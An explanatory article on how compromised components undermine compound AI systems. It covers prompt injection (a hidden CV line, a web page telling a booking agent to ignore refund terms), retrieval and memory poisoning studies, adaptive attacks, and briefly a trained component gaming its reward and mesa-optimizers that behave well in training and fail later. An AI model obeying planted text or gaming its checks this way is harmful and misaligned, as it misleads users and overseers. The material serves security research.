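# How Compromised Components Undermine Compound AI Systems with Sound Goals

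## Compound AI systems and their parts

A compound AI system is software that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as AI models, document search and external programs (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024). Examples include a chatbot that searches the web before it answers and a coding system that writes thousands of candidate programs, runs them and keeps the best. The term first appeared in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. The post contrasts a compound AI system with an AI model on its own, which is a statistical model, such as one that predicts the next piece of a text.

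A designer can give a compound AI system the right goal and still get the wrong result, because the system takes in information, judges its options and acts through its components, any of which may be faulty or under someone else's influence. Zaharia and colleagues noted in 2024 that combining components can create security risks that the individual models do not have.

Developers accept those risks because a combined system can do more than a model alone. In a hypothetical example from Zaharia and colleagues, a model solves 30% of coding contest problems. Tripling its training budget raises that to 35%, while sampling the original model many times and testing each answer might raise it to 80%. Components also give a model access to information newer than its training data. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) defines compound systems more narrowly than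 the Berkeley group does, requiring a large language model at the centre. The Berkeley definition is more useful for studying failures because it also includes game-playing programs that pair a neural network with a search.

These systems are now ordinary products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement) as of the end of 2025. Twenty of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Nearly all run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault in one family could affect many products at once.

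In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) used 20 case studies and a survey covering 86 systems in production or pilot use to study how teams build agents. Of the 22 respondents who answered a question about models, 59% said their systems combined several. Nine of the 20 case studies had elaborate retrieval pipelines. In 68% of systems, agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, but the interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and they advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

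AI agents were still rare across the economy in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 88% of surveyed organisations used AI, but the share deploying agents was in single digits in nearly every business function. Agent use probably understates how common compound systems are, because a simple question-answering tool that searches documents is a compound system but not much of an agent.

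### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company runs an assistant that handles supplier invoices, and an employee asks it to pay an invoice if the invoice matches the company's order. The top-level objective, the goal that the designer or user specified for the whole system, is for the company to pay what it owes and nothing else.

The assistant first needs the purchase order, the contract and any recent correspondence, which sit somewhere in a large collection of documents. The retriever is the component that selects them. In the common design that Chen and colleagues describe, software cuts every document into short passages and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training arranges these vectors so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When a request arrives, the system converts it in the same way and ranks the passages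 by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the request's vector and d is a passage's vector. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever then passes on the k highest-ranking passages, where k is a small number that the developer sets. Other retrievers match exact words, or combine both methods and reorder the results with another model. In all of these designs, the score measures relevance and does not account for whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

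Many assistants also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions that the system writes and later searches. Some agents extract lessons from their past successes and failures and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. A mistaken note can therefore affect a request made weeks later.

Ordinary code now joins the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, the retrieved passages, the notes from memory and a list of available tools into a single prompt, and sends it to the language model. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete.

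A tool is a program that the system can run in response to the model's output, such as a database query, a web search or a bank transfer. The model usually receives only a tool description, a short text giving the tool's name, purpose and inputs, and not the tool's code. If the model's output names a tool and supplies the inputs in the agreed format, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt for another model call. In the invoice case, the model outputs a call to search the orders database, and the search returns the quantity and price as text. Outside suppliers often provide both the tool and its description.

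Before anything irreversible happens, the system may score its options. Say the assistant drafts eight assessments of the invoice and forwards the one with the highest score. The scoring component is a learned critic, a term that covers any trained part that grades candidate answers, steps or positions. A reward model is the best-known kind. Developers train it on pairs of outputs in which people have marked the better one, and in the standard formulation it learns to give each output a number r such that

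P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A reward model can pick the best of several drafts at run time, as in this example. More often, developers use it to train another model to produce high-scoring outputs, and a fault in the reward model then carries over into the trained model's behaviour. A process reward model grades each step of reasoning separately. In game-playing programs, a value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

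Critics already affect which answers reach users in some deployed systems. Of the 31 respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate outputs, 52% use a language model as a judge. In some of the case studies, a human expert reviews only the answers with low confidence scores from the judge and a random sample of those with high scores. If the judge gives a bad answer a high score, the expert can catch it before it reaches the user only if it is in the random sample.

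When there are too many options to grade, the system needs a search procedure. AlphaCode 2, a Google system for programming contests, generates up to a million programs per problem, then filters and scores them. Tree of Thoughts, a method for reasoning with language models, branches over partial lines of reasoning and backtracks from unpromising ones. Procedures that explore step by step depend on a search heuristic, an estimate of which options to explore first and which to discard. An option discarded early never reaches the later checks, however good they are.

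The last step is the action, in which the software sends the payment. An error that had existed only as text in a prompt now causes money to go to the wrong account.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

The prompt in this example contains text from at least the developer, the employee and the supplier, whose emails the retriever may have picked up. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs. If an applicant hides a line in the CV saying that it should be approved for interview, the model may treat that line as an instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with queries that keep user input separate from commands. David C argues that language models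 have no such boundary, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the point formally. A language model's first operation is to replace each token with a vector, and the word "pay" gets the same vector whether the developer or the supplier wrote it. They then ask how well an ideal observer could tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

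½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of representation have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the ideal observer errs 5% of the time.

The initial token vectors for instructions and data certainly overlap, since both use the same vocabulary. Deeper in the network, each vector also reflects its position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume some overlap there without proving it. Their argument is a good reason to doubt any guarantee that relies on the model alone, but it gives no estimate of how often a real model will confuse instructions with data. Developers can lower that rate by marking untrusted passages or by training models to give priority to instructions. But the markers are also made of tokens, so an attacker may be able to write them too.

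### Sound objectives and three sources of failure

An objective is sound if the designer would get the intended result when every component did its job. An assistant with the goal of leaving no invoice unpaid would pay fraudulent invoices even if every component worked perfectly, so the remedy is a better goal. When the objective is sound, the components may still fail to serve it, which theorists call the problem of subsystem alignment. A reward model can be hard to classify because it looks like a statement of the goal, but it is a component trained to estimate what people prefer, and its estimate can be wrong even when the goal is right.

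Components fail to serve a sound objective for different reasons. The simplest is random error, as when the model misreads a digit or the retriever misses the contract. Pan and colleagues use the standard engineering definition of reliability, the probability of failure-free operation for a given period in a given environment, which suits random error well. If ten independent steps each succeed 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time. Tests on typical cases can measure such errors, and repetition can reduce them. If three independent readings of an invoice are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time.

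The assumptions behind that arithmetic fail when an adversary compromises a component. A compromised component is one whose behaviour an adversary has altered or can steer, and it fails on the inputs the adversary cares about. Its average accuracy is then a poor guide to its performance on those inputs. A retriever that works for 99.9% of ordinary requests may fail on every request about one supplier's bank details because someone has planted a document to target them. Taking three readings does not help if all three rely on the planted document.

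The remaining source is a latent flaw, an exploitable weakness in a component that nobody has tampered with. It can do harm without any adversary, because the system's own optimization can find it. Suppose a critic gives a very high score to one kind of wrong answer, and one draft in 10,000 is of that kind. A system that writes a single draft will almost never be affected, but one that writes 10,000 and keeps the highest-scoring draft has a 63% chance of producing at least one such answer and selecting it. A million drafts would contain about a hundred, so more search, which ordinarily improves the result, here makes failure nearly certain. AlphaCode 2 has some protection because it can run its programs and discard those that fail, but a system that grades written assessments of invoices has no equally direct test. An outsider who discovers the flaw can also exploit it on purpose, and the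 critic is then a compromised component as well.

### How researchers describe and measure attacks

Security claims make sense only relative to a threat model, a statement of who the adversary is, what that adversary can read, write or change, and what counts as success. In the recruiting example, the adversary is an applicant who can write one document, cannot see the developer's instructions and succeeds by getting an interview. A defence that stops the applicant may do nothing against a much stronger adversary, such as an employee who can edit the system's tools. Threat models also limit the scope of negative results. Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which a program outside the model authorises tool calls, so their impossibility result does not apply to an invoice assistant whose payments such a program must authorise.

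The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which it achieves its aim. The rate per scenario can be much higher than the rate per attempt if each scenario allows several attempts. For example, an attack that works in 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Writers often quote published rates without specifying whether they are per attempt or per scenario. In their introduction, Pant and colleagues quote a 54.2% attack success rate against circuit breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal representations, and do not say there what it is a share of.

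The rate also depends on how much the attacker knew. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. David C warns against filters that block known malicious phrases, since an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. Such a filter could stop every attack on a fixed test list and still fail against an attacker who studies it. Results against adaptive attacks therefore deserve more weight, although a low rate may only mean that the testers lacked the time or skill to find an attack that works. Real attackers will probably need several tries to find one too, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls as a possible early sign of an attack.

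## Why a correct goal does not protect the whole system

Theories of rational choice usually describe an agent as picking the action with the highest value. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, write this as arg max f(a), meaning the action a for which the function f is largest. A compound AI system splits the same calculation among several components, so the formula needs more letters:

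a* = arg max V(a | E), over all a in C

outcome = T(a*)

C is the list of candidate actions, E is the evidence the system has gathered, V is its estimate of each action's value given E, and T is the tool that carries out the chosen action a*. The top-level objective, U, measures how well an outcome serves the user, but it does not appear in the calculation. U can affect the result only because designers built V to estimate it, gathered C and E with it in mind, and connected a tool that carries out the system's requests.

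A correct goal is enough under some conditions. Suppose C includes the best available action, T carries out every request exactly, and V scores every candidate within ε of its true value. The result is then at most 2ε worse than the best possible. The best action scores at least its true value minus ε, the chosen action scores at least as high, and the chosen action's true value is at most ε below its own score. A low average error does not give this guarantee, because a single badly overrated candidate can be chosen.

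### One booking, with one corrupted part at a time

Suppose an agent must book the cheapest refundable flight. Flight A costs $400 and flight C costs $380, both refundable. Flight B costs $320 but is not refundable. The scoring rule excludes non-refundable flights and gives every other flight a score of minus its price. Flight A gets −400, flight C gets −380, and the agent books flight C. The table shows what happens when one part goes wrong and everything else works.

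| Corrupted part | What changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence (E) | Flight B's listing falsely describes the fare as refundable | The agent books flight B, and the traveller cannot get a refund |
| Candidate list (C) | The search tool leaves out flight C | The agent books flight A and pays $20 too much |
| Scoring (V) | A learned critic gives flight A's airline a bonus worth $30 | Flight A scores −370 and beats flight C, so the traveller again pays $20 too much |
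| Instructions | Text on a web page directs the agent to ignore refund terms | Flight B scores −320 and wins |
| Booking tool (T) | The tool buys flight B when the agent requests flight C, and returns a confirmation for flight C | The traveller holds a non-refundable ticket, and the agent's records show a refundable one |

The goal is correct in every row, and stating it more precisely would not change any of the outcomes. The harm varies a good deal. A missing candidate costs $20, while the false refund terms appear to save $60 but cost the full $320 if the traveller cancels.

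A manager who read the agent's log would often find nothing wrong with its reasoning. Flight B is the best choice given the false listing, and flight A is the best choice when flight C is missing. When the booking tool is corrupted, the agent still chooses the right flight. A more capable model would do no better unless it could check its information against an independent source, such as the airline's own records.

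The formula has no separate letter for instructions because they reach the model in the same prompt as the evidence. The text on the web page enters as part of E and causes harm by changing V. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a 2026 survey of threats to AI agents, makes the related point that an attacker can redirect an agent by changing its objective, its record of progress or its constraints, without compromising the underlying model.

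Booking agents already show some of these weaknesses in experiments. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, presenting each choice in two orders. Five of the models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, picked the option listed first 88% to 100% of the time. A travel site could therefore decide nearly all of those models' bookings by reordering its results, without making a false statement. The other 23 models responded to the hotels' features but weighed them differently from one another. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. When a request leaves the trade-off between price and quality open, V depends on which model the developer picked.

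Two other benchmarks resemble the flight example. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), the standard task is to find the cheapest option that meets a particular user requirement, and the cheapest option overall always fails it. In 46% of the test situations, the relevant attribute appears only on a details page, so an agent that compares only the summary listings lacks the information to choose correctly. In 12%, nothing suitable fits the budget and the agent should book nothing. *CAVEAT* (2026) studies shopping sites whose interests conflict with the shopper's. It keeps the products, prices and best choice fixed while varying how the site presents them, and it excludes prompt injection and fake reviews. Any loss it measures therefore comes from kinds of persuasion that human shoppers already face.

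### Random and adversarial failure

Components often fail without an attacker. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) classified 150 incidents from open-source projects and company deployments. In one of them, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model, but queries still used the old one. The retriever kept returning passages, most of them irrelevant, and the generator wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. About half of the incidents were silent in this way and took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

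Most of the causes were mundane, such as stale indexes and slow tools. Three of the failure types that Paul and Nandy list look like attacks, and each accounts for 4% of incidents. Those figures may be too low, since they included only incidents with a documented cause, and a competent attacker would try to hide the cause.

Random faults are much easier to budget for. If p(x) is the share of ordinary requests that have input x, and F is the set of inputs on which a component fails, then

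P(failure) = Σ p(x), over all x in F

Suppose the booking agent misreads refund terms on one input in 10,000 and each mistake costs $320. The expected loss is about three cents per booking, which most companies would accept. Now suppose a seller discovers which wording causes the mistake and puts it in listings that 5% of requests reach. The failure rate rises roughly 500-fold to about 5%, and the expected loss rises to $16 per booking. The agent is as accurate as before on any given input, and only the input distribution p(x), which the seller now partly controls, has changed.

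The seller has to find the wording first, which gives some protection. But blind guessing would take about 10,000 attempts on average, which is little work for anyone with a copy of the component. The developer could easily run 1,000 ordinary test bookings without seeing the fault.

Security engineers have known about the difference between accidental faults and deliberate attacks for decades. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe a British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card but did not tie the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine wrote someone else's account number onto his own card and withdrew the victim's money with his own PIN. An honest customer would never have come across the flaw, and random damage to a card would be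 very unlikely to expose it.

Anderson and Needham compare a network under an opponent's control to "Satan's computer", whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts it with "Murphy's computer", which only makes random errors. The broken index resembles Murphy's computer, while the seller resembles Satan's. Even very small programs are hard to get right on Satan's computer. The protocols that Anderson and Needham discuss exchange only a handful of messages, yet researchers took 12 years to find a serious flaw in one of them and 17 years to find a flaw in another, which Needham had co-designed.

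Tests of single components do not reliably predict how a whole system will respond to an attack. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) notes that these tests can underestimate a system's robustness, because an earlier component may alter a malicious input enough to make the attack fail. They can also overestimate it, because an attacker can concentrate on the few inputs that get past every stage.

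### Subsystem alignment

Components can also work against the goal because of how designers divided up the task. In their blog post *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), Demski and Garrabrant trace the conflict between parts to subgoals, pointers and search.

Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to complete it. In one paper's example, an agent that builds houses needs stairs, but it should not create a sub-agent whose only goal is stairs. The booking agent might have a fare-finding component that developers trained to return low prices. If the component returns only non-refundable flights, the right answer never gets into C.

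Components exist to make the problem smaller, so in practice each one gets a pointer, a simplified stand-in for the goal, instead of the full goal. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a designer can tell a component to do X without in effect telling it to convince the rest of the system that it is doing X. Suppose a developer rewards a booking component during training whenever the word "refundable" appears in its report. The component can then earn full reward by learning to write the word, even if the booking is not refundable. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone or something optimizes for it.

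Nobody knows how to write some components by hand, so developers have a training process search a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the selected program may itself be an optimizer with its own objective, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Its objective only has to produce good scores on the training cases, so it can differ from the developers' goal. Similarly, evolution selects for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. In the worst case, a mesa-optimizer behaves well during training and fails later, when failure does the most damage.

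That last possibility is much more speculative than the others. In the comments on the 2018 post, Garrabrant calls one scenario of this type, in which the part responsible for accurate beliefs manipulates the rest of the system to gain control, "pretty unrealistic". But subgoals and pointers cause trouble even in quite simple components. They also leave hidden flaws that outsiders can find and exploit. For example, an airline that learns how the fare-finder works could fill its results with cheap, restrictive tickets.

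Demski and Garrabrant also want systems to be robust to relative scale, meaning that safety should not depend on the parts being about equally capable. Garrabrant's post *Robustness to scale* describes a system in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the suggester improves faster than the verifier, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. One commenter doubts that this is a serious worry, because developers can often measure the relative abilities of two parts and small training updates keep them close. Another replies that the two parts may be doing different tasks, and that training could improve one faster than the other.

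The optimistic view is reasonable when the developer trains both parts, but less convincing when an outsider supplies the plans. A seller can rewrite a listing with the newest available model, while the agent's critic stays as it was at release. The developer has not measured the seller's ability and cannot control how fast it grows.

### The Busy Beaver argument

Demski and Garrabrant argue that, for arbitrary code, catching a bad component by observation alone can take longer than any computable bound. They imagine a program that should print only 1s, where a single 0 is a catastrophe, and a developer who can see the output but cannot understand the code.

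For a program p, let W_p be the time until p first prints a 0, or infinity if it never does. Let BB(L) be the largest finite W_p among all programs of length L. A developer who has seen a program of length L print BB(L) 1s in a row can be certain that it is safe. After fewer 1s, the developer cannot be certain, because the slowest bad program would have produced the same output so far.

BB(L) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In a standard version, S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) with n internal states can take from a blank tape before it halts. If someone could calculate S(n) for every n, they could run any n-state machine from a blank tape for S(n) steps and know that it would never halt if it was still running. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm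 can do, so no algorithm can calculate S(n) for every n.

The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that the fifth is 47,176,870. The sixth is unknown, but it is larger than a tower of exponents 2^2^2^… whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, finding the sixth value would require solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a famously difficult question about whole numbers.

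Averaging over programs does not help the developer, because dividing BB(L) by the exponential number of programs of length L still leaves a function that outgrows every computable one. Accepting only fast programs does not help either, since a slightly longer program can go far longer before its first 0.

The argument applies only to testing. The work on S(5) shows that a person can learn much more by analysing the code. One five-state machine runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. Nobody could watch it for that long, but Blanchard and colleagues proved that it never halts. They did the same for every other non-halting machine among the 181,385,789 they examined, although 13 needed individual proofs. Large neural networks are much harder to analyse in this way.

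The argument also concerns worst-case certainty about programs that can run forever. A real component has finite memory and a limited working life, so the practical obstacle is the number of possible inputs rather than uncomputability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token inputs, and a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present) may need just one of them. A developer might reasonably assume that ordinary training rarely produces programs with backdoors. That assumption is no longer safe if an outsider supplied or altered the component, because the outsider may have deliberately chosen a program that passes tests.

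### Objections to the subsystem argument

Several readers of *Subsystem Alignment* thought the problem was more manageable than the post suggested. Rohin Shah questioned the assumption that sub-agents must have competing long-term goals. A person can have the subgoal of writing a blog post without rechecking every word or trying to perfect the post forever. Components could similarly pursue subgoals for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or with only normal strategies.

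This answers the stairs example well, but whether it applies to a component that an outsider has corrupted depends on where the limits are implemented. If the component learned during training to use only normal strategies, an attacker who alters it can remove that restriction. A time limit or a list of permitted actions can survive the attack if separate software enforces it.

The commenter nostalgebraist argued that engineers already handle many such problems by restricting what a component can output. One of nostalgebraist's own models only selects which of several items to show a user, and nostalgebraist thought that replacing it with a superhuman intelligence would do little harm if the output were restricted in the same way. This objection applies to corrupted components too, because the restriction works whatever the reason for the bad output. A corrupted critic that can only name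 flight A, B or C cannot empty the traveller's bank account. But it can still name flight B, and a component that selects which items to show can hide flight C.

Davidmanheim replied that the designer cannot pass the full objective to a subsystem, so its goal is never fully defined, however clever or simple the subsystem is. He added that adversarial cases are much worse than ordinary statistical errors, for which engineers have good corrections. The first point matters little for corrupted components. In the example, "cheapest refundable flight" is a complete goal, but giving it to a booking tool that an attacker controls achieves nothing. The second point applies directly, because corrections for random error assume that nobody is choosing the errors.

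*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) gives some idea of how much narrow outputs help. Wu and Lim tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions and writes no text. They placed malicious instructions in the tool results it read, in 510 test cases with three possible actions each. Jev chose the attacker's action in 1.8% of cases. Wu and Lim then let an automated attacker revise each attack up to 24 times, using the probabilities that Jev reported for each action. That raised the attack success rate to 3.5%, counting only cases in which at least three of five fresh attempts worked.

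These rates are low, but they come from one version of one model, and the adaptive attacker could only combine a small set of prefixes, suffixes and repetitions. Only one attack succeeded in the 468 cases where the safe action began with a large lead and the attacker controlled only part of the text that Jev read. Nearly all the remaining successes came from the other 42 cases, where the lead was small or the attacker had written most of the text. A booking agent could easily face the same conditions, since competing fares are often close and the seller writes the listing.

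## Poisoned retrieval and memory

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from passages that a retriever has looked up. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the collection so that the retriever selects them and they mislead the system. The attacker needs no access to the model or the company's software, because many collections take in public web pages, wikis that anyone can edit, or incoming email. A supplier could add a document to the invoice assistant's collection just by sending a message.

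### Two conditions for a planted document

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out what a planted document has to do. It must rank among the k passages that the retriever passes on, which they call the retrieval condition. Once it is in the prompt, it must also lead the model to the attacker's answer, which they call the generation condition. In terms of probabilities:

P(attack succeeds) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes | retrieved)

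The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the user's question matches it almost perfectly but contains no false claim for the model to repeat. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition.

PoisonedRAG tested its attack on 100 factual questions from each of three standard question sets. The attacker picked a wrong answer for each question and planted five texts per question in the collection the system searched. The attacker could not read that collection or query the model and, in the harder version of the test, knew nothing about the retriever. In that version, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, whose collection holds about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Without the attack, the system answered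 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

The retriever passed only five passages per question to the model, and nearly all of them were planted. The model therefore received almost unanimous false evidence, even though only five of the 2.7 million texts were planted.

Simpler attacks in the same study show that both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, texts that only repeated the question filled all five places but produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. False passages without the text added to aid retrieval took about half of the places and succeeded on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, passages of this kind took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. Ordinary misinformation is therefore enough for some questions, even if its writer knows nothing about retrieval.

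The attack is less effective with a single planted passage, but the size of the drop depends on how answers are scored. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on 100 HotpotQA questions with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. With five planted passages per question, 96 answers contained the attacker's answer. With one, 60 did, although 17 had contained it before any poisoning. They then used another language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim or merely mentioned it. With one planted passage, the judge classified 35 answers as endorsements and nine more as uncertain.

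Zou and colleagues also compared text matching with human judgement, and the two differed by at most eight percentage points. The gap is probably wider with one planted passage because the model's input also includes genuine passages, and its output may contain both answers.

### How a realistic pipeline loses planted text

The system in the original experiments ranked whole texts and sent the top five straight to the model. Many production systems first split each document into short passages, or chunks, and a dense retriever (one that compares vectors) selects candidates from them. A reranker, a slower model that reads the request and each candidate together, then keeps the few that best answer the request. The language model writes its answer from those.

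Planted text can fail to reach the model at several points. A chunk boundary may separate the false claim from the words meant to get it retrieved. The reranker ranks passages higher if they make sense on their own and contain an answer, so it may reject a chunk that scored well only on vector similarity.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured the loss from chunking with a signal retention rate. For a request q and a planted document D,

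SRR = max s(q, c) / s(q, D), over all chunks c of D

where s is the retriever's similarity score. A rate of 1 means that the best chunk matches the request as well as the whole document did. They tested 100 planted documents per attack, and with chunks of 128 characters the median rate for PoisonedRAG was 0.319. For CRCP, an attack that they designed to survive both chunking and reranking, it was 0.807. Rerankers reliably promoted a chunk only when the rate was about 0.70 or higher. At this chunk size, every PoisonedRAG document fell below that level, compared with 7% of the CRCP documents.

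In end-to-end tests across six models and three question sets, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 84% to 93% of questions when the system had only a retriever and a model. Chunking and reranking cut that to between 12% and 17%. CRCP succeeded on 89% to 96% of questions in the full pipeline, and on 70% to 86% in a separate test with 128-character chunks.

Success rates from the simpler systems therefore don't reliably predict how the same planted text would perform in a system with chunking and reranking. Those stages stopped attacks designed without them in mind, but an adaptive attack recovered nearly all of the lost success, so they shouldn't be treated as a defence. The adaptive attacker needs more resources, either open models similar to the victim's retriever and reranker or a way to query the reranker's scores. An ordinary dishonest supplier may have neither, though similar open models are much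 easier to get if the company uses a popular public reranker.

Two details make the size of the drop uncertain. First, a 128-character chunk holds only about 20 words. With 512-character chunks, PoisonedRAG's median retention rate was about 0.71, close to the level that rerankers accept. Second, Zou and colleagues limited the false part of each text to roughly 30 words, which would usually fit inside one 512-character chunk. The loss at that size suggests that Nie and colleagues tested longer documents, so short planted texts may survive chunking better than these figures indicate.

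The scoring problem that Dahal and Xiong describe probably also affects these results. In the system without chunking or reranking, Nie and colleagues count 88% of GPT-4o's answers on Natural Questions as successful attacks and 33% as correct. These total 121%, so at least 21% of the answers must have counted as both.

Other experiments also found that attacks break easily when the pipeline changes. According to *Confundo* (2026), slightly rephrasing a planted text can halve an attack's effectiveness. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), adding keyword search to vector search cut one attack's retrieval success from 38% to zero.

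### What the attacker has to know

Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the exact query, but a real attacker usually has to guess it. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the query the attacker knew. They ran 623 queries against two small collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 medical documents). Their main measure was target exposure, the share of queries for which at least one document planted for that query reached the top ten results.

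An attacker who knew the full query could nearly always get planted documents retrieved. With a retriever that combined keyword matching and similarity in meaning, five planted documents per query gave a target exposure of 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus. A single document did almost as well, at 100% and 89%. Additional documents mainly pushed legitimate ones further down the ranking.

Partial knowledge of the query was often enough too. For 162 long SciFact queries, Sung and colleagues planted documents that contained only two randomly chosen words from the query, about a fifth of its significant words, and target exposure was still 39.5%. With four words, about 40% of the significant ones, it rose to 89.5%. An attacker who wanted to plant false bank details could probably guess four words that the invoice assistant will search for, starting with the supplier's name. The NFCorpus results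 are weaker evidence about partial knowledge, because half of those queries had no more than two significant words.

Sung and colleagues also varied how widely the contamination spread. In the tests above, they poisoned one query at a time, so planted documents made up 0.10% to 0.14% of the collection. They then planted five documents for every query at once, which raised the share to 22% on SciFact and 31% on NFCorpus. With a retriever based only on similarity in meaning, 80.5% of NFCorpus queries returned a document planted for them, but 96.6% returned at least one planted document, including those meant for other queries. On average, planted documents took seven of the top ten places. An investigator who checked only the topics the attacker targeted would underestimate the damage.

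These figures cover retrieval alone. Sung and colleagues did not chunk the documents or generate any answers, and their collections contain far fewer legitimate documents competing with the poisoned ones than a collection of millions of texts would. Reordering the results for variety left target exposure unchanged, but they did not test a reranker that scores how well each passage answers the query. Even so, the retrieval condition looks fairly easy to meet for an attacker who can guess the topic. Nie and colleagues found that the later stages are harder to get past.

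Deleting a planted document may not immediately remove its influence. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, describes a 2024 demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant, exposed content from a confidential document that its owner had supposedly deleted. The leaked information was genuine, but an assistant that still draws on a deleted document could also keep repeating a planted falsehood.

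### Memory poisoning

A system with memory can keep a falsehood for much longer, because it writes notes about what it has read. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely suggests the user likes to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the claim as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice. By then the email is no longer in the prompt, and the note looks as if it came from the user.

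Memory poisoning adds a step to the two conditions for a planted document, because the system must first save the false entry:

P(attack succeeds) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(acted on | retrieved)

The attacker needs no access to the memory itself. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls only a document or web page that the assistant reads, and takes no part in later conversations. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests, and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, saving it in only 15 of the 200 tests that concerned an agent's actions. For systems in which separate software manages the memory, *Hidden in Memory* estimates that all three steps succeeded, and the assistant's later conversation followed the attacker's aim, in 41% to 74% of tests, depending on the model.

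The design of the memory also affects how vulnerable a system is. Yang and colleagues ran 155 long sequences of tasks on five memory systems and planted one false text in each sequence. All five systems were susceptible, to widely varying degrees, and tailoring the text to the memory system made the attack more effective. *MemPoison* (2026) reports corruption rates of 55% to 67% for ten undefended agents. The most vulnerable memories stored text whole. Memories that broke text into separate facts were more robust, much as chunking weakens some planted documents.

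*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two working agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and finds Hermes much easier to poison. Hermes automatically puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of each session, so any poisoned entry there is almost certain to be retrieved. The study concludes that agents that save and recall information more freely, to do better on long tasks, are easier to poison.

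False entries can also multiply. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the original entry stays in memory, from propagation, in which the agent writes new entries based on it. An agent that forwards an invoice because of a false preference may record that it did so, and that record then supports the preference. Deleting the original entry would leave the new one in place.

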